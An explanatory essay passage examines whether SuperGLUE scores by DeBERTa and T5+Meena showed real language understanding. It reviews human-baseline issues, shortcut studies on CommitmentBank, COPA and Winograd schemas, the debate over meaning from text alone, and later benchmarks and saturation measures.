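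However, the test favors people. A human majority is most likely to be wrong on items that divide the five workers, so removing those items raises the human score almost automatically. Choosing the items on which five models agreed would presumably help the models. The wider lead is evidence that ambiguous items lower the human score, but 10.2 is not a fairer estimate of the true difference than 6.6.

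Models also did worse on the unanimous items of some tasks, which Declerck and colleagues take as a sign that the models had learned quirks of the data. The clearest case is GLUE's version of the Winograd puzzles, where BERT's score fell from 65.1 to 59.3. But at the time, no system on the GLUE leaderboard had done better on that task than always giving the most common answer, so the drop may only mean that this answer was less common among the unanimous items.

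Bowman told VentureBeat in January 2021 that the models' result reflected real innovations in machine learning, including learning from unlabelled text. Declerck and colleagues conclude that there is no real evidence of superhuman performance, but also that nobody can claim people are still better without results from a properly designed test.

People may really have done better than both models on WSC. They answered all 146 items and the majority was right every time, while DeBERTa and T5+Meena each got six wrong. A lucky sample or bad labels can't easily explain the perfect human score.

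## Did the result show understanding, and which tests came next?

DeBERTa and T5+Meena could have reached their scores without much understanding if SuperGLUE's tasks contained enough shortcuts. Researchers can test for shortcuts. Some critics argue that no score on such tasks could show understanding, because a system that has only processed text has no access to the things the words are about. Experiments alone can't settle that objection, because it depends on what understanding is.

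### Five rules for CommitmentBank

CB draws its items from CommitmentBank, a collection of real passages in which a clause follows a verb such as "think" or "know". The system has to say whether the speaker takes the clause to be true. Jiang and de Marneffe (2019), in *Evaluating BERT for natural language inference*, wrote five rules for the task:

1. If the verb comes with a modal such as "might" or "could", answer "entailment".
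2. If the speaker says "I don't think", "I don't know" or "I don't believe", answer "contradiction".
3. If the verb normally implies that the clause is true, as "notice" does, answer "entailment".
4. If there is some other negation, answer "contradiction".
5. Otherwise, answer "neutral".

These rules gave the right answer on 203 of the 250 test items, or 81.2%. BERT scored 85.2% after fine-tuning on CB alone and 91.2% with extra training on a larger entailment dataset. Even the better version did much worse where the rules failed, with an F1 of 68.5 on those 47 items compared with 89.4 on the other 203.

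The second rule may not be a shortcut. Someone who says "I don't think the shop is open" usually means that it's closed, and a reader who draws that conclusion is using knowledge of English. Filler words are a clearer example of a shortcut. About 80% of the contradictions in the training set come from transcribed conversations, so "uh" and "I mean" predict the answer "contradiction" even though they have nothing to do with whether two statements contradict each other.

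The same task in a Russian counterpart of SuperGLUE was even easier to game. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks* (2021) describes simple rules, including one based on the text's word count. These rules did about as well as large pretrained models when combined with crude guesses for the items they didn't cover.

Jiang and de Marneffe did not test DeBERTa, but the five rules could explain only part of its score. The rules' accuracy and F1 average 76.3, and the DeBERTa ensemble scored 96.7. Even if DeBERTa learned all five rules, it must have answered most of the other 47 items correctly some other way.

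### Controlled tests on COPA and Winograd schemas

Kavumba and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, looked for shortcuts in COPA, the task of choosing which of two answers is the more likely cause or effect of a given sentence. They trained RoBERTa on the answers without the given sentence, and it still chose correctly 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some common words appeared more often in right answers than in wrong ones. When only one of the two answers contained "was", for example, that answer was correct in 62% of cases.

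The team then labelled 190 of the 500 test items "easy" because the model had answered them correctly in all three training runs without seeing the first sentence. They labelled the other 310 "hard". They also wrote a mirrored version of every training item, with a new first sentence that made the wrong answer right. For "The stain came out of the shirt", the right cause is "I bleached the shirt" and the wrong one is "I patched the shirt". The mirrored item begins "The shirt did not have a hole anymore". Every answer is now right once and wrong once, so a model can't tell from an answer's words alone whether it is right.

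| Model | Training data | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | original | 83.9 | 71.9 |
| BERT | with mirrored items | 74.7 | 74.4 |
| RoBERTa | original | 91.6 | 85.3 |
| RoBERTa | with mirrored items | 88.9 | 89.0 |

BERT had clearly used the shortcut, since its 12-point advantage on easy items vanished once the shortcut stopped working in training. But its overall score fell only two points, so it could do much of the task without the shortcut. Kavumba and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa doesn't seem to rely on such cues, which is a little generous given its six-point gap on the original data. The mirrored items also doubled the training data. With the same amount of data as before, RoBERTa scored 85.4 on the hard items, almost unchanged, so its improvement there probably came from having more examples.

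This study didn't include DeBERTa either, but the DeBERTa ensemble scored 98.4 on COPA, getting only eight of the 500 test items wrong. Even if all eight were hard items, it still got 97% of the hard items right. Word frequencies of this kind therefore can't explain its score, though subtler patterns might.

The evidence on Winograd schemas is harder to apply to SuperGLUE. These puzzles come in pairs of sentences that differ in one word. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave a model credit only if it solved both sentences of a pair, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. They tested versions of BERT and two of its relatives, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

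Researchers trained a RoBERTa model on a large set of similar puzzles. On the original collection of 273, it scored 89.7% on single sentences and 79.4% on pairs. The researchers then deleted the two nouns from each puzzle, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", which nobody should be able to solve. The model still got 40.4% of the pairs right, so the collection must contain some shortcuts.

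Elazar and colleagues also tested models without any training on such puzzles, and concluded that all of them performed at chance. That holds for WinoGrande, a newer crowdsourced set on which the best model solved 20.8% of pairs, but the same model solved 57.6% on the original puzzles. The team trusts the WinoGrande result more because that set has fewer shortcuts, though they concede that some of its sentences are unnatural. SuperGLUE's test items differ from both sets and are more straightforward. The study is good evidence that Winograd scores can be inflated, but it doesn't establish by how much DeBERTa's was.

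In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) warns against applying findings about older models to newer ones. BERT did slightly worse than chance on SuperGLUE's Winograd task and DeBERTa scored 96%, so an explanation of BERT's failures may have little relevance to DeBERTa. From a 2021 conference, Bowman randomly sampled ten papers that analysed pretrained models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. However, a higher score does not show that a newer model has stopped using shortcuts, because the model may just use them better.

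### The entailment diagnostic

SuperGLUE's broad diagnostic set is a different kind of check because it has no training examples of its own from which a model could learn the dataset's quirks. People scored 76.6 on it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, by Tedeschi and colleagues, lists the results of the five leading systems in 2023, all of which beat the human baseline on SuperGLUE as a whole. PaLM had the highest diagnostic score of the five, 72.9, and three others scored between 67.8 and 72.3.

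Vega v2, which led the main ranking, scored −0.4. It also had a perfect 100 for stable answers on the gender-bias set. A system that gives the same answer to everything would produce both results, so the team may not have submitted real predictions for the sets that don't count toward the ranking.

The other four results suggest that strong entailment scores only partly carried over to sentences chosen to test negation, quantifiers and similar features. But the human score comes from only 100 of the 1,104 items, and a few more mistakes would have erased the humans' 3.7-point lead over PaLM.

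### Can text alone teach meaning?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language (its observable part, such as marks on a page) cannot learn its meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and understanding as working out that intent from the expression. The intent concerns something outside language, such as a window the speaker would like someone to open. A model that only predicts text is trained on expressions alone, so they argue it has no way to learn the intents those expressions are related to.

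They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but learns to predict one person's replies well. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes that person's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages used to get that reply. She may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

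The story contains two claims. The first, that the octopus doesn't know what "bear" refers to, follows fairly directly from the definition. The second, that it will give useless answers, is a prediction and much weaker, since an octopus that had read thousands of books about bears and weapons might send excellent advice. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text makes no difference, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. But this assumes that it can't generalise from the responses it has seen. Bender and Koller also tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a 2019 model, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots do far better, which is evidence against the prediction but doesn't affect the definition.

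Bender and Koller exempt systems trained on labelled reading tasks from their argument. A label such as "entailment" gives information about how two meanings are related, so a model might learn "some aspects of meaning" from it. DeBERTa and T5+Meena both had this kind of training. Bender and Koller also call SuperGLUE a step in the right direction, because a system that captures meaning should do well on many different tasks. But they warn that if a system beats the level of agreement between human annotators on a crowdsourced dataset, the dataset probably contains patterns unrelated to meaning. On that view, the models' nine-point lead on MultiRC is a reason to suspect that the dataset contains such patterns.

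In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) give perhaps the best reply by rejecting the definition. "Justice" has meaning but refers to no object, and people can think about an "aphid-sized accordion" although there isn't one. The physical features of stamps don't settle what "postage stamp" means either, because we would recognise a stamp made of glass or one that existed only online. They argue that meaning depends on the concept's role among other concepts. For example, you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone delivers the letter.

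If meaning lies in such relations, a model could learn much of it from text, because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They don't claim that models have every part of a concept. The octopus lacks some parts of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like, but it may have others.

Some of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence is circular here. They cite success on tasks such as Winograd schemas to show that models have grasped relations between concepts, but whether such success shows this is what is in dispute. Their evidence from inside models is better. Models trained only on text represent colour words in a way that partly matches how people perceive colours. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that these learned relations are only "shadows of meaningful human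 language use". This objection assumes that meaning needs contact with the world, which Piantadosi and Hill deny.

Bowman accepts Bender and Koller's argument under some definitions of meaning, but points out that it predicts little. Under their definition, a translation program that built a detailed internal model of the world from text alone, and used it to interpret every sentence, would still be working without meaning. The argument therefore can't be used to predict how well a system will do on tasks that take place entirely in text, as all of SuperGLUE's do. Bowman also thinks understating what models can do is dangerous, because a company that sees a system working well has little reason to trust researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore their warnings about its harms.

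### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Philosophers and language researchers still disagree. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words have a particular meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker intends one, and that models have no intentions. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) argues that words can refer to things through their history of use, even if the speaker knows little about those things. A model trained on human text might inherit that connection. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) contends that if a model can pass the Turing test while violating a theory of grammar, the theory should give way.

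Some newer arguments rely on what researchers find inside models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a simple mathematical transformation can closely align representations learned from text with those learned from images. This counts against the octopus argument, because it suggests that text carries much of the structure that sight would provide. It doesn't show that a text-only model can match the parts of that structure to the right objects.

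*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, calls the field "deeply divided" and concludes that current models do more than parrot text but don't fully understand it. In one of its examples, GPT-4 deciphered a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Newer reasoning models do much better, though the likelihood of the answer still affects them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a machine can understand by one account of understanding but not by another.

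SuperGLUE scores can't show which of these accounts is right. A high score is evidence of understanding if understanding means handling the relations between pieces of text, but only to the extent that shortcuts don't explain the score. None of the eight tasks tests for understanding if it requires a connection to the world beyond text.

### From saturation to harder tests

A more practical problem was that SuperGLUE soon had little room left to measure progress. In January 2021 Bowman told VentureBeat that there was no reason to think it could "detect further progress in natural language processing", apart from a small remaining margin. He was right about the margin, as the best score barely rose afterwards. He also said that no successor was on the way.

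One response was to keep changing the test. On Dynabench, a platform from 2021, people write new examples and try to find ones that a model gets wrong. The test becomes harder as models improve, so it should take longer to saturate.

Bowman objects that these examples are tied to the models they were meant to defeat. Almost any model makes some mistakes, so with enough effort people can build a test on which it scores zero, however good it is. Similar models will also do badly, while a model with different weaknesses may look better than it is. Even a careful person could score zero on a test made up of items where they disagree with the majority. Bowman therefore considers absolute scores on such tests meaningless as measures of ability, but treats their use for comparing models as a separate issue. Tedeschi and colleagues add that the examples may overemphasise rare cases, and that most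 Dynabench tasks had no human score when they wrote.

The other response was to make tests broader. MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. The estimate for human experts was 89.8%, which happens to equal SuperGLUE's human baseline. In December 2023, Google announced that Gemini Ultra had passed that estimate with 90.0%. That result used 32 sampled answers per question, and the model scored 83.7% with the more usual method. OpenAI's o1 reached 92.3% in 2024.

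BIG-bench (2022) went further in the same direction, with more than 200 tasks from about 450 contributors. Many of the tasks had little to do with SuperGLUE's reading and entailment exercises.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, doubt that breadth solves the problem. They object to treating any limited set of tasks as a measure of general ability, since somebody has to choose the tasks, and the choice reflects what was available and convenient. SuperGLUE fits this description, since its makers kept only tasks on which BERT did badly. The objection is weaker against MMLU if people read its score only as a result on exam questions in 57 subjects, but it applies once they call the score a measure of intelligence or general understanding.

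Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, combines the two approaches. It has 2,500 difficult questions from specialists in many fields, and its makers rejected questions that leading models could answer. The best models scored below 10% at first, but Bowman's objection applies here too, because this selection guaranteed low initial scores. In November 2025, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools such as web search.

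Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common saturation has become. They compare the best score on a benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and ask whether the difference is large relative to the uncertainty from having a limited number of test items, n:

uncertainty = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / uncertainty)²)

An index near 1 means the top systems are practically tied. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the team counts as high saturation. The formula leaves out human scores because models can outscore people and still differ clearly from one another.

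In October 2022, SuperGLUE's top five scores ranged from 90.4 to 91.3 on about 28,000 test items. The index formula uses the square root of the number of items, which the team chose to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. If we treat SuperGLUE as one large test, the formula therefore counts its 28,000 items as 168, giving an uncertainty of 3.1 points and a very high index of 0.92. With the full number of items, the index would be almost zero.

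The count of 29 is therefore less reliable than it looks. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. Their order changed little, however, so comparisons between benchmarks are more reliable. Saturation was lower on benchmarks with more test items and tended to be higher on older ones, although the simple trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

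Keeping the test answers private, as SuperGLUE did, made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks kept them private, which is too few to tell whether it matters.
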